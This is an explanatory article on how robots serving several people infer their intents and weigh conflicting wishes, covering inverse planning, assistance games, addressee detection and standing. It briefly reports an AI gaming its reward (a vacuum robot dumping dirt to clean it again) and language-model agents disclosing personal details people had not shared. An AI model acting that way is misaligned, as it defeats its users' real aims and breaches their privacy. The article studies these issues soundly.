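# Robots among several people: how to model differing intents and weigh them in planning

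## What changes when a robot faces several people instead of one

Robots that work around people seldom deal with one person at a time. A care robot may take instructions from a nurse while it helps a patient, a home robot serves a whole family, and a self-driving car carries a passenger through streets full of other drivers. Research on such robots has nonetheless concentrated on single users. *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) identifies this gap in work on adapting robots to personal preferences, and gives the counterexample of an assistive robot that serves a caregiver and a care recipient whose preferences conflict. As recently as September 2026, Patel and Chernova (2026), in *Robots That Take Initiative*, formalised home assistance around one user and treated other people only as a hidden influence on what that user wants. Methods for groups mostly extend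 these single-user methods and use the same terms.

### A robot as a planner

A planner is a program that chooses actions by their expected consequences. It uses a set of states (where the robot, the people and the objects are), a set of actions, and a model of how each action changes the state. A reward function, or utility function, scores how good each outcome is. The planner looks for the policy (a rule that gives the robot's action in each situation) with the highest expected total reward. The standard mathematical form is the Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the present state and action.

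Writing the reward function by hand is risky even without people in the room. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) retells a textbook case in which a vacuum robot earns reward for cleaning up dirt, so its best policy is to dump the same dirt and clean it up repeatedly. When a robot assists someone, the reward that matters is that person's own, and the robot has to infer it. The robot may need to know the person's intent, which is what they are trying to bring about now. The end state they intend is the goal. It may also need to know their preferences, which are how they rank outcomes beyond the present task. Someone who generally cares more about clean floors than about home cooking can still be on the way to the stove to cook.

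### Reading one person's goal from behaviour

Planning runs from a goal to actions. Inverse planning runs the other way and asks which goal would make the observed actions sensible. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, turned this everyday inference into a calculation. The calculation needs an assumption about how goals produce actions, and the common choice is the noisily rational model, on which people choose better actions more often, though not always:

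P(action | goal) ∝ exp(β × value of the action for that goal)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". Dividing the right-hand side for each available action by the total over all of them makes the probabilities sum to one. The value of an action is the reward the person can expect from taking it and continuing from there. β (beta) measures how reliably the person picks the better action. At β = 0, all actions are equally likely. As β grows, the probability concentrates on the best action, or evenly on the best ones if several tie. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a goal given the actions is then proportional to the probability of the actions under that goal times how likely the goal seemed beforehand.

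Suppose a person in a hallway wants either the vacuum cleaner in a cupboard on the left or the stove in a kitchen on the right, and the robot thinks both equally likely. For either goal, a step towards it is worth 2 more than a step away. With β = 1, someone who wants the vacuum cleaner steps left with probability 0.88, and someone who wants the stove does so with probability 0.12. A single step to the left therefore raises the robot's confidence that the person wants the vacuum cleaner from 50% to 88%. With β = 0.1 the same step raises it to only 55%, and with β = 3 to 99.8%. A robot that sets β too high thus becomes too confident from little evidence. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports, from experiments and theory, that overestimating β is particularly harmful and that estimating it from the person's behaviour helps.

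There is some evidence that people reason in this way. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum showed 16 participants short animations of a dot moving through a maze towards one of three marked goals, paused each animation partway, and asked how likely each goal was. In some mazes, a gap in a wall offered a short cut to one of the goals. When the dot walked around the wall instead, participants rated that goal less likely, and the model also assigned it a lower probability. The version of the model that fitted best allowed the dot's goal to change along the way. The mazes were much simpler than a kitchen, with three known goals and a full view of the layout. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that inferring people's values accurately will require richer models of human limitations than a single noise parameter.

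The same method becomes inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from demonstrated behaviour, when a whole reward function replaces the goal. Both methods usually assume that the person acts as if nobody were watching, which can cause errors that no value of β removes. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) gives an example in which a person and a robot build one of two shapes from blocks. At a certain point, the first shape requires a block at the side, while the second can take a block at the side or on top equally well. The person wants the first shape and places a block at the side. A perfectly rational builder would always do this for the first shape and half the time for the second, so a robot that started with 30% belief in the first shape ends at 46% and completes the second. If the robot's starting belief in the first shape is below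 one third, the person has no move that prevents the wrong result.

### The one-person assistance game

The solution is to let the person teach and to have the robot expect teaching. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues built this into a model now called an assistance game, in which a robot helps a person whose reward function it does not know at first. The human and robot act in the same environment and receive the same reward. Only the human observes the parameter θ (theta), which determines that reward. The robot starts with a belief about θ and updates it as it watches the human. The robot can share a person's reward without sharing their tastes. For example, it can learn from people's behaviour in the morning that they want coffee, and it should then get them coffee without wanting any itself.

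One of their examples, about office supplies, shows why a person in this game may do better by acting differently from how they would act alone. The person first makes two items in any mix of paperclips and staples. The robot then makes either 50 of each or 90 of one kind. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple 1 − θ. The person has θ = 0.52, a very slight preference for paperclips, and the robot starts by treating every θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Alone, the person would make two paperclips. If the robot interprets this as expert behaviour, it concludes that θ is above one half and makes 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If the person instead makes one of each, giving up 0.04, and the robot interprets this as near-indifference, it makes 50 of each, worth 50. Both do better when the person teaches the robot, and the designer did not have to add teaching as a separate aim.

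Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trained an assistant to help build houses in the video game Minecraft, with more than 10^400 possible goals. Earlier assistance games had fewer than 20. Human players needed significantly fewer actions with the assistant than alone and rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for an expert human assistant. However, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, proved that in repeated play, under a standard assumption about computational complexity, no efficient algorithm can guarantee in the long run more than about 63% (1 − 1/e) of what the best joint strategy would achieve. This limit applies even with one human and one assistant who share a goal.

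### Three people and one free hour

Ana, Ben and Chen are an invented household whose robot has one free hour to vacuum, cook or fold laundry. Chen is asleep after a night shift and would not benefit from vacuuming.

| Plan for the hour | Ana | Ben | Chen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuuming | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Cooking | 7 | 3 | 8 |
| Folding laundry | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Doing nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If Ana lived alone, the robot would only have to learn that she likes vacuuming best. With Ben and Chen there, it has no single objective to learn. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left people with competing objectives to future work, and *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extended the assistance game to several people whose reward functions may differ. If the robot spends the whole hour on one of the three chores, switching to another makes somebody worse off. Economists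 call such plans Pareto-optimal, because no one can gain without someone else losing. To choose among them, the robot needs a social welfare function, a rule that combines several people's utilities into one number to maximise, and it could watch the household for years without finding that rule in anyone's behaviour.

The robot also has to learn more about each person when it serves several people instead of one. Fickinger and colleagues studied a setting in which people repeatedly pick among a few options while the robot watches, and then the robot picks for everyone. With one perfectly rational person, the robot only needs to see that person's favourite. With several, they proved that a robot can know everyone's favourite and still, in some cases, fall short of the best collective choice round after round. In the household example, vacuuming is worth 10 to Ana and cooking is worth 7, so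 she loses 3 if the robot cooks instead of vacuuming. If cooking were worth only 1 to her, vacuuming would still be her favourite, but she would lose 9. Perfectly rational people are harder to learn from in this setting because they never pick their second choice, so the robot can't tell how close it came to their first.

Modeling the three people separately also fails, because what one person does depends on the others. Ana may leave the vacuum cleaner in its cupboard because Chen is asleep, and a robot that models only Ana would conclude that she cares little about the floor. *Help or Hinder* (Ullman, Baker and colleagues, 2009) extended inverse planning to cases where one agent's goal is to help or hinder another, for instance in getting up a hill. The first agent's movements then make sense only together with what the second is trying to do. People also react to the robot. *Robot Planning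 with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (Dragan, 2017) models interaction as a dynamic game, in which several agents act over time, each pursuing its own ends while reacting to the others. Even with one human and one robot, solving the game exactly takes too much computation. If their rewards differ, the game also has many equilibria (combinations of strategies that neither side would leave on its own), and the robot cannot tell which of them the person is playing.

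The table's columns also share one scale only because the example stipulates it, and behaviour does not reveal such a scale. In the noisily rational formula, β and value occur only as a product, so a person with utilities twice as large and a β half as large would behave identically. A robot that watches Ana and Ben make choices therefore cannot tell whether Ana cares more or merely chooses more carefully. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that estimating β requires a separate reward function for calibration. Fickinger and colleagues instead assume that each person's utilities add up to 1. In the household, that would turn Ana's 10 for vacuuming into 0.45 and Chen's 8 for cooking into 0.62, giving Chen the larger stake. One can defend this as giving everyone an equal say, but it also gives a person who hardly cares about any of the options as much influence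 as a person who cares a great deal.

In the one-person game, the person also had no reason to misrepresent what they want, because human and robot gain and lose together. With several people, each pursues their own utility while the robot pursues some aggregate, and Fickinger and colleagues point out that this gives people a reason to misrepresent their preferences. Ben gets 9 from vacuuming and 3 from cooking, so he might gain by acting as if he hated the smell of cooking. A rule is strategy-proof if nobody can gain by misrepresenting their preferences.

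The robot's choices may also change how the people get along. If it cooks for Chen in every free hour, Ben may come to resent Chen, or take over the vacuuming himself and expect some gratitude for it. A table of fixed utilities can't represent either reaction. The nearest evidence comes from Patel and Chernova, who tested home-assistance methods on a single simulated user, played by a language model that adapted to what the robot did. Methods that had looked strong with an unchanging user did much worse, and some created more work than they saved. Fixed utilities are probably even less reliable for three people who also adapt to each other, though this is only a guess.

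### Serving people and moving among them

A robot can treat the wishes of different people differently. It acts on behalf of some people, called principals, and affects others, called bystanders, without acting for them. In Dragan's example, a self-driving car has the same objective as its passenger, while other drivers want to reach their own destinations and sometimes compete with the car for the road. The car has to find out what its passenger wants and act on it, but its first task with the other drivers is to predict what they will do.

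Prediction alone is hard, because people are more than moving obstacles. Dragan describes cars that plan only to stay out of everyone's way, and so get stuck at a four-way stop or never manage to merge on a highway. Her group instead modelled the human driver as responding to the car's plan in their own interest. In a driving simulator, a car with this model earned significantly more reward than one that treated the driver as an obstacle, partly by merging in front of people it expected to slow down. The other driver's delay is not part of such a plan unless the designer includes it in the car's reward, so a robot can predict bystanders very well and still treat them badly.

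People can also switch between bystander and principal during a task. *COMMET* (2025), a system for home robots that come into conflict with people, distinguishes a person who is using the space the robot needs from a person who tries to give the robot a command while it is busy. A guest standing at the sink is a bystander. Once the guest asks for a glass of water, the robot must decide whether to treat the guest as a fourth principal, and whether to give the guest's wishes as much weight as Ana's.

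## Working out who is present and whose wishes count

When the guest asks for a glass of water, the robot needs to identify the people concerned before it can work out what they want. It has to establish who is in the room, who is talking to whom, and who came together. It also needs to know each person's role, such as owner, carer, child or visitor. Some of the people it affects are out of view, such as Chen, who is asleep behind a closed door, and a neighbour downstairs who will hear the vacuum cleaner.

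In the household example, this list determines whether there is a conflict. If only Ana and Ben count, vacuuming is the best plan for both and the robot has nothing to weigh. If Chen counts too, the robot has to choose between people. A robot that counts only the people its camera can see would start vacuuming without detecting any disagreement.

Not everyone on the list is clearly a principal or a bystander. *Spoken Language Interaction with Robots* (Marge, Espy-Wilson and Ward, 2020), a report from a US National Science Foundation workshop, notes that the people around a robot can be members of its team, complete bystanders or anything in between. It also calls for robots that can tell whether a remark is meant for them.

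### Who is talking to whom

A robot with one user can usually assume that speech is meant for it, but when two people are in the room, much of what it hears is not. *BEARING* (2026) reports that in conversations among several people, sound direction helps far more with identifying who is speaking than who is being addressed. The usual cue to the addressee is where the speaker's eyes and head point, but even hand-made labels of people's focus of attention only weakly separated remarks to one person from remarks to the whole group.

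Head direction misleads because people often look at something other than the person they are talking to, and a robot attracts looks. Zhu, Miyoshi and Okafuji (2025), in *Whom to Respond To?*, give the example of a visitor who looks at a guide robot while telling another visitor about it. They recorded 60 videos of two people talking with a small, remotely operated humanoid in a staged shopping-mall setting, and compared methods for deciding whether the robot should respond and to whom. A simple gaze rule was right 65.5% of the time when speakers looked at the person they were addressing, and 30.0% of the time when they did not. The language model GPT-4o scored 67.0% and 22.4% in the same two cases, and a model that Zhu and colleagues trained on these conversations scored 72.2% and 60.0%. Even on the same kind of staged conversation it was trained on, their model's overall accuracy was only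 66.2%, compared with 63.8% for the best earlier method, because speakers mostly did look at the person they meant.

How often people talk to the robot also matters. Suppose that one in five of Ana's remarks is for the robot. She faces it during 90% of those remarks, and also during 30% of her remarks to Ben, because it is moving around behind him. When she speaks while facing the robot, the probability that she is talking to it is 0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3), or 43%. Most of these remarks are for Ben, so a robot that relied on head direction alone would often interrupt the two of them. If her wording is also three times as likely in a remark to the robot as in one to Ben, and the two cues are independent, the probability rises to 69%.

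Al-Ratrout, Sharmin and Barmaki (2026), in *Who Is Talking to the Agent?*, tested how language models combine these cues. They generated 40 conversations between two people and an artificial agent in a virtual room, and told the agent in text where each speaker was facing. On 320 turns, the wording did not reveal whom the speaker was addressing. When the speaker faced the intended listener, adding head direction raised the accuracy of one model, qwen3.6, from 56% to 99.5%. When the speaker faced someone else, adding it lowered accuracy from 55% to 9.2%. Warning the model that head direction could mislead made only a modest difference.

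The 9.2% overstates the failure, because the wording on those turns was deliberately ambiguous and head direction, almost the only evidence, pointed the wrong way. A human listener might have made the same mistake. Another model, nemotron3, failed more clearly by responding to 61.9% of remarks whose wording plainly addressed the other person. All of the models were mid-sized open ones that fit on a single graphics card, so larger models may do better.

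Giving the agent more information about the people present also had a drawback in the experiment. When the agent had profiles of both people and one asked about the other, it often used details that the second person had not mentioned in the conversation. With one model, this happened in 45.3% of answers. A household robot therefore also needs to determine what it may tell each person about the others.

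Looking for exactly one addressee may also be a mistake. If Ana says "someone should do the floor" while looking at Ben, she may be speaking mostly to him and partly to the robot. Mori, Inoue and colleagues (2026), in *On the Structure of Address in Multi-Party Dialogue*, had several annotators judge who was being addressed in human conversations and estimated a continuous level of address from their judgements. Listeners' gaze and backchannels (short signals such as "mm-hm") were both associated with address. A robot could use such a level to wait briefly when it is only partly addressed, instead of answering at once or ignoring the remark.

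### Who belongs together

People talking in a group tend to stand so that they can all face one another, which researchers call an F-formation. *Social Group Human-Robot Interaction* (Nigro, Akinrintoyo and colleagues, 2024) describes its three zones: the o-space in the middle, which the group reserves for its interaction, the p-space where the members stand, and the r-space outside. A robot that cuts through the o-space is intruding even if it touches nobody. Software usually finds such groups by detecting each person, estimating their position and orientation, and clustering people who are close together and turned towards each other.

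A robot can also use this geometry to judge whether someone wants to talk to it. Bohus, Saw and Horvitz (2014), in *Directions Robot*, placed a small humanoid near the lifts of an office building to give people directions. The system estimated the probability that each person wanted to interact from how central and how large their face was in the camera image and how often it was turned to the front, as a proxy for being in an F-formation with the robot. Above a probability of 0.8, the robot started a conversation with the person or added them to an existing one, up to three people. This rule relies on people positioning themselves this way when, and only when, they want to interact. It fails when two visitors arrive together and one turns to the other to ask for the room number, because that visitor's face is then in profile even though the question is part of the conversation with the robot.

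Models trained on single users have the same weakness. Nigro and colleagues describe a system that learned from one-on-one sessions to recognise when a child had lost interest. It did worse with groups, because children in groups also disengaged by talking to each other. Their review covers 44 papers from 2015 to mid-2024, and most of the experiments had easier conditions than a family kitchen. Of the studies with autonomous robots, 82% involved only two or three people, and 11 of the 25 studies of conversation gave each participant a separate microphone.

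None of the 44 surveyed papers tried to detect subgroups or the relationships between people. This matters for the survey's example of a hospital reception robot, which should check in a patient, direct the family and remind a caregiver of appointment times. A robot using these methods could find that three people form a group, but not that one is the patient and another her paid carer. Current language models could perhaps infer these roles from the conversation, but a guess seems a weak basis for deciding who may give instructions about medication. The robot should probably get the roles from whoever sets it up, or ask.

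### Robots that approach people one by one

Even robots built for groups often ignore the group. *The Individual-Targeting Assumption* (Tanjim, Mayen and colleagues, 2026) systematically reviews work on proactive robots, which start or manage interactions without waiting for a command. The reviewers searched three databases and Google Scholar for work from 2000 to 2025 and followed citations, finding 338 papers. Two researchers independently screened titles and abstracts and agreed closely (a Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, of 0.81). This left 103 papers, and reading them in full left 63. The reviewers noted recurring patterns in each paper, merged them into themes, and settled their research questions afterwards.

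In 38 of the 63 papers (60.3%), the robot treated the people present as separate targets and relied on each person's gaze, distance, orientation and speech. The review calls this the individual-targeting assumption. Twenty of these papers acknowledge no limitation with groups, 15 mention one, and three document how the approach failed but don't build an alternative. In 29 papers (46.0%), the robot modelled at least one property of the group, such as how evenly its members shared the speaking time or who was looking at whom. Four papers fall into both categories.

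Group-aware work almost all concerns robots already in a conversation. When a robot approaches a group from outside, 22 of 24 papers rely on individual targeting (the review's discussion gives 22 of 25). Of the four papers that have group-aware methods and include an approach, three use those methods only once the conversation has begun, and the fourth uses the F-formation to plan where the robot moves. No paper addresses how a robot could tell whether a group is open to being approached. This is partly because the task is harder, since an approaching robot has only a brief and noisy view, while a robot in a conversation can measure speaking time for several minutes.

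Tanjim and colleagues identify three ways in which these robots fail. In engagement misdetection, which they found in six papers, the robot misreads a signal between group members, such as a glance at a companion, as a loss of interest. They report that the directions robot's error rate roughly doubled when it dealt with several people instead of one. In social ratification blindness, found in nine papers, the robot addresses one person before the group has agreed to engage with it. Fischer and colleagues had observed this agreement in a field study of a robotic trash can, where people sitting together exchanged glances before they turned to the robot. The most common failure, found in 18 papers, is bystander neglect, where the robot engages one member and leaves out the rest. The "bystander" here is anyone left out, which can include a principal. In an experiment by Mutlu and colleagues,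 people the robot addressed departed from its planned conversation to bring back a companion it was ignoring.

The review's counts do not support its claim that the three failures form a causal chain, in which misread signals lead the robot to skip the group's agreement and then to exclude people. At least 12 of the 18 papers with neglect report no misdetection, and a robot can read everyone's interest correctly and still talk to only one person. The reviewers also calculated no agreement score for the themes and used a lenient standard for calling a robot group-aware, so the 60.3% is best taken as "more than half". Not every such case is an error, since strangers waiting at the same desk are separate targets.

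### Who has standing

Even a robot that gets all of this right may not know whose wishes should count. Ben is a principal even when he sits silently while Ana talks to the robot. A stranger who shouts an order through the window is addressing the robot but isn't a principal just for doing so. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, uses the term standing for having one's views included when a machine's values come from a group. He separates standing from how to measure those views and how to combine them. He argues that designers have to settle standing at the start, because any procedure for deciding who counts already needs participants. Women in the United States, for instance, gained the vote when men voted to give it to them. Obeying whoever the robot notices is also a rule of standing, and it favours people who are loud and nearby.

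Suppose Rosa, who is 84, is recovering from a broken hip. Her daughter bought the robot, and a paid carer, Tom, visits every day. Rosa asks the robot to bring her walking frame so that she can go into the garden alone. Tom has told the robot to keep the frame away from her until he is there, because she fell last week.

If standing follows ownership, the daughter or someone she appoints decides. This rule is easy to program, keeps strangers from commandeering the robot, and leaves control with the owner, who may have to answer for any damage. But it gives Rosa no say over her own movements in her own home. Baum describes the same problem on a larger scale with self-driving cars. A car that learns its driving style only from its occupants may travel faster and pollute more, and the people who bear the pollution have no influence on it. He cites a study in which energy efficiency per mile varied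 by 13% depending on how the car was programmed.

A person's role is a better guide to whether they know what is safe. Tom is trained and answerable for Rosa's care. His role also limits his authority, since being her carer gives him no say over what she watches on television. But it gives him interests of his own too. If Rosa stays in her chair, Tom has less work and less risk of blame, so the robot cannot easily tell whether an instruction serves her or him. The robot also has to verify roles and notice when they end.

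Giving extra weight to the most vulnerable person seems to favour Rosa, who has the most to lose. But the robot would still have to choose between respecting her wish to go out and protecting her hip. If it protects her hip, somebody else has to judge what is good for her, and her vulnerability becomes a reason to overrule her. Vulnerability can justify making sure that somebody is heard, especially if they have trouble speaking up, but it doesn't determine what the robot should do after that.

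Giving everyone equal standing spares the designer from ranking people, but here it would let Tom and the daughter outvote Rosa on whether she may walk into her own garden. The designer must also still decide whom to include, and Baum's discussion of children shows how hard that is. Elections exclude children because they supposedly lack the judgement to vote, but about a quarter of the world's population is under 15. Parents may represent their children's interests fairly well, but no one alive has a comparable stake in representing future generations, whom Baum considers at greater risk of being left out.

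The remaining option is to include everyone the decision affects. Baum traces this to the intuition that people should have a say in decisions that affect them. It explains why Chen and the neighbour downstairs count even though neither is giving the robot orders. But it is hard to know where to stop. The walk affects Rosa most, but it also affects Tom, who may have to lift her if she falls, and the daughter, who will worry. If worry counts as being affected, anyone who cares enough about how other people live gets a say in it.

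None of these grounds works well alone, partly because standing covers two questions, whose interests the robot must consider and who may give it instructions. Being affected is a good test for the first, and ownership and role are better tests for the second. On this view, the guest at the sink can expect the robot not to bump into them and can ask for a glass of water, but cannot change the week's meals. Rosa's interests count in everything the robot does for her, and she can give it instructions about her own life. Her dispute with Tom remains, because both may instruct the robot about the walking frame. Settling it requires a priority rule or mediation between them.

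People outside the room also shape what the robot should do. Patel and Chernova's framework for proactive robots assumes a single user, but an appendix describes the problems that several users would raise, without offering a method for solving them. The robot would have to learn what each user values and resolve the inconsistencies, and Patel and Chernova expect a household to need some hierarchy of control or ownership. They add that family, caregivers, doctors and the law may impose constraints even when the robot does not assist them directly. A doctor or caregiver might specify values meant to protect the user's well-being, and Patel and Chernova call arbitrating between these and the user's own preferences "a genuine ethical problem". One such value is preserving the user's autonomy, so a professional's instruction could also support Rosa's walk. They place fixed legal and ethical constraints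 unambiguously at the top of the hierarchy. That works for clear prohibitions, but the law often leaves harder questions to judgement, such as whether Rosa can decide about the risk for herself.

One practical step is to list the stakeholders, as *RobotValues* (2026), a benchmark of value conflicts for household robots, does for each scene. It labels whether each stakeholder would support, oppose, have mixed feelings about or be neutral towards every action the robot could take. The list includes the robot, but the instructions treat it as an acting system, not as a person with rights. For Rosa's request, such a list would include the absent daughter and show that someone would oppose each option, whether bringing the frame or withholding it. A language model infers the benchmark's stances from a description of the scene, but a robot in a real home would have to learn them from the people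 themselves.

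## Inferring several people's goals from what they do

A robot can still use inverse planning when it sees several people, but each hypothesis has to cover everyone's goals. These are goals within one scene, such as getting a box through a door. Lasting preferences take many scenes to learn. Robots that move among people also estimate finer quantities from people's motion, such as how much distance they like to keep.

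### Treating each person separately

The simplest method runs the single-person calculation once for each person. If Ana is choosing a book while Chen makes tea, and neither is reacting to the other, the robot can keep a separate list of goal probabilities for each of them. This loses no information when each person's actions depend only on their own goal and the robot's starting beliefs about them are independent, because the probability of any combination of goals is then the product of the separate probabilities.

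The method fails when one person's actions depend on what another is doing. Suppose Ben approaches a closed door with a heavy box and Ana steps to the door. She may be helping Ben, or she may be leaving for her own reasons. The robot starts with a probability of 0.3 that she is helping. If she is, stepping to the door now is better than standing still, and the noisily rational model gives the step a probability of 0.8. If she is leaving, she would do better to wait until Ben and his box are through, so the step has a probability of only 0.2. (With β = 1, each figure corresponds to a difference in value of about 1.4.) Bayes' rule then gives:

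P(helping | step) = (0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.63

If the model leaves Ben out, there is no basis for predicting that Ana will wait. People walk up to a door whether they want to open it or leave through it, so the step is equally likely under either goal and the probability of helping stays at 0.3.

The difference can change what the robot does. Suppose it could hold the door itself. This would be a gain of 4 if Ana is leaving, because Ben would otherwise have to put the box down, and a loss of 3 if she is helping, because two helpers would block the doorway. If the robot puts the probability that she is helping at 0.3, the expected gain is 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 3 = 1.9, so it drives to the door and probably gets in the way. At 0.63, the expected loss is 0.4, so it stays where it is.

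Ana might also want to keep Ben out. A model can represent both helping and hindering by making one person's reward depend on another's:

Ana's total reward = her own reward + w × Ben's reward

A positive w makes Ana help Ben, a negative w makes her hinder him, and a w of zero makes her indifferent to how he fares. Her early actions often don't show whether she wants to help or hinder, because someone who wants to block the door also has to walk to it first. If the robot shifts 5 percentage points of prior probability from leaving to hindering, and gives her step toward the door a probability of 0.8 under hindering as well as helping, the step raises hindering from 5% to 10% and helping to 59%. To tell the two apart, the robot has to wait and see whether Ana pulls the door open or leans against it.

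### Why beliefs about different people are linked

So far the robot has known where Ben was going. Suppose instead that he is equally likely to be taking the box through the door or to a cupboard across the room. If he is going to the cupboard, the doorway is free, so Ana steps to the door with a probability of 0.8 if she is leaving and 0.2 if she is helping him. After her step, the robot's beliefs are:

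| | Ben is going through the door | Ben is going to the cupboard |
|---|---|---|
| Ana is helping Ben | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| Ana is leaving | 0.14 | 0.56 |

Ana's step leaves the probability that she is helping at 30%, but it lowers the probability that Ben is going through the door from 50% to 38% and links the robot's estimates of their goals. If Ben then turns to the door, the probability that Ana is helping rises to 63%, and if he turns to the cupboard, it falls to 10%, even if Ana doesn't move again. A robot that keeps a separate list of probabilities for each person can't make these updates, because it doesn't store how one person's goal depends on the other's.

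People's actions also depend on what they expect the robot to do. Brooks and Szafir (2019), in *Building Second-Order Mental Models for Human-Robot Interaction*, give the example of people walking past a robotic arm that is packing a box. Someone who expects the arm to stay over the box walks close by, while someone who thinks it might swing out keeps further away, even though both are going to the same place. A robot that ignored these expectations could wrongly infer from the detour that the second person has a different destination. Brooks and Szafir's method assigns a probability to every pair of a goal and an expectation about the robot, then adds up the probabilities for each goal across all the expectations.

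In one experiment, 102 online participants steered a figure past a virtual agent that stood still, moved at random, headed for a fixed goal or chased them. Participants knew which behaviour to expect, and their moves carried information about that expectation, although the inference was noisy. The method assumes that people don't revise their expectation during the encounter. In a household, Ana and Ben may also expect different things of the robot, which again multiplies the number of hypotheses.

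### How the number of hypotheses grows

Three people with five possible goals each have 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 combinations of goals. If each person may instead be helping one of the other two, each has seven options, which makes 343 combinations. Some of these make no sense, because if Ana is only helping Ben and Ben is only helping Ana, neither has anything to help with. Removing the 23 combinations that contain such a circle leaves 320. With five people and the same five goals, 50,000 combinations remain after circles are removed.

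The amount of computation depends on how many hypotheses there are and on how hard each one is to evaluate. To calculate how likely an action is under a hypothesis, the robot has to solve a planning problem to work out what a sensible person would do if the hypothesis were true. When people act as a team, the planner also has to consider their moves together. If each person can move in four directions or stand still, one person has 5 options at every step and a team of three has 125. Researchers have mostly reduced the computation by restricting what a hypothesis can describe.

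### Inferring who is on whose team

In *Theory of Minds*, Shum, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2019) describe groups by who cooperates with whom. Their hypotheses, called composable team hierarchies, start from very simple behaviour, such as moving at random or taking the best nearby option without regard to anyone else. Best response finds the best plan for one person when everyone else's behaviour is fixed. Joint planning finds the plan a single controller would choose to maximise the sum of several people's rewards, and each person then carries out their own part. Replacement treats people whose behaviour is already worked out as a predictable part of the surroundings, which leaves a smaller planning problem for everyone else.

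The robot can apply these operations in sequence. To predict what Ana would do if Ben and Chen were working together against her, the robot starts with a simple guess about how Ana will act and treats it as part of the environment. It then plans jointly for Ben and Chen, holds their plan fixed, and finds Ana's best response. The robot can use this kind of hypothesis to predict actions even in a room it has never seen, because it computes them from the layout. There are five ways to divide three people into teams, but 52 ways to divide five people, and each division allows simpler and more sophisticated plans.

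Shum and colleagues tested the method on a grid version of the stag hunt, a standard problem about cooperation. Three hunters move among two stags and two hares. A hare is worth 1 point to the hunter who catches it. A stag is worth 20 points, but at least two hunters must enter its square together, and they split the points. In the experiment, 37 online participants watched nine scenes unfold and rated how likely each pair of hunters was to be cooperating. The method's estimates closely matched the average ratings, and a single move often revealed a team. In one scene, two hunters seemed to be cornering a stag until one of them turned off for a hare, after which neither the participants' ratings nor the method's estimates pointed to a team.

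In another scene, participants were quicker than the method to assume cooperation. Giving cooperation a higher starting probability brought the method's judgments closer to theirs. Participants also predicted the hunters' next moves, and the method's predictions correlated with theirs above 0.7. A version with best responses but no joint planning did worse.

These results measure only how well the method agrees with onlookers, because the hunters were figures in designed scenes and had no real intentions to infer. Cooperating hunters also always converged on the same square, so a simple rule about who is moving towards whom might have done well too. Shum and colleagues plan tests with doors and buttons, where such a rule would fail. Those tests matter for robots in a home, where people who help each other often move apart, as when Ana holds the door and Ben walks away from her. Shum and colleagues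 also say that the representation does not easily capture social norms, punishment or dislike, and that the computation scales poorly with the number of agents.

### Inferring who is doing which part of a task

When people already share a task, the robot can limit its inference to who is doing which sub-task. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Too many cooks*, developed Bayesian Delegation, in which each hypothesis allocates everyone present, including the robot, to a sub-task. If two cooks have a tomato and a lettuce to chop, there are four allocations, two in which they take one vegetable each and two in which they work on the same one. With three cooks there are eight. The list stays short because it includes only sub-tasks that somebody could already start, so no hypothesis has anyone combining chopped vegetables before any have been chopped.

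Allocations that the group could finish quickly get a higher starting probability. As everyone acts, each agent updates by the formula:

P(allocation | actions) ∝ P(allocation) × product over agents and steps of exp(β × value of the agent's action for its sub-task)

Each agent also infers its own role this way, using only actions that everyone can see. This helps agents that cannot talk to each other arrive at the same allocation. The agent then plans its next move using the most probable allocation. If the others have different sub-tasks, it predicts their movements with simple plans and keeps out of their way. If it shares a sub-task with another agent, it plans for both as a single planner would, then carries out its own part. This lets two agents pass food across a counter that neither can get around.

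Considering only the most probable hypothesis saves computation, but it doesn't account for how bad a mistake would be. In the door example, suppose the penalty for getting in Ana's way were 1 instead of 3. The robot should then go and hold the door, with an expected gain of 0.8, even though Ana is probably helping. A robot that treated the most probable hypothesis as certain would stay away.

Wang and colleagues tested the method in nine combinations of kitchen and recipe, inspired by the video game *Overcooked*. The agents could not communicate and had at most 100 steps. The method was compared with versions that started with equal probabilities or never updated their beliefs, with agents that never shared a sub-task ("divide and conquer"), and with greedy agents that ignored what the others were doing. The table gives the average number of steps to finish. The last column shows results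 for each type of agent when paired with the other types.

| Method | Two of the same type | Three of the same type | Mixed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Delegation | 35.3 | 34.5 | 48.3 |
| Equal starting probabilities | 50.4 | 56.8 | 48.8 |
| No updating | 37.6 | 41.3 | 50.0 |
| Divide and conquer | 71.6 | 67.2 | 62.5 |
| Greedy | 71.1 | 75.9 | 63.4 |

With two agents, most of the benefit comes from good starting probabilities. Updating them from behaviour saves only 2.3 steps, which could easily be chance given standard errors of 1.4 and 1.6 steps. With three agents, updating saves 6.8 steps, which is more convincing and fits the idea that inference matters more as a group grows. In mixed pairs, however, Bayesian Delegation performs only slightly better than the version with equal starting probabilities. Mixed pairs are probably more like a home, where the robot's partners do not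 run its software.

No person cooked with these agents. In a separate experiment, 45 online participants watched six scenes with two agents and judged who was doing what. Bayesian Delegation matched their average judgements better than the other four methods. There was no such comparison for three agents.

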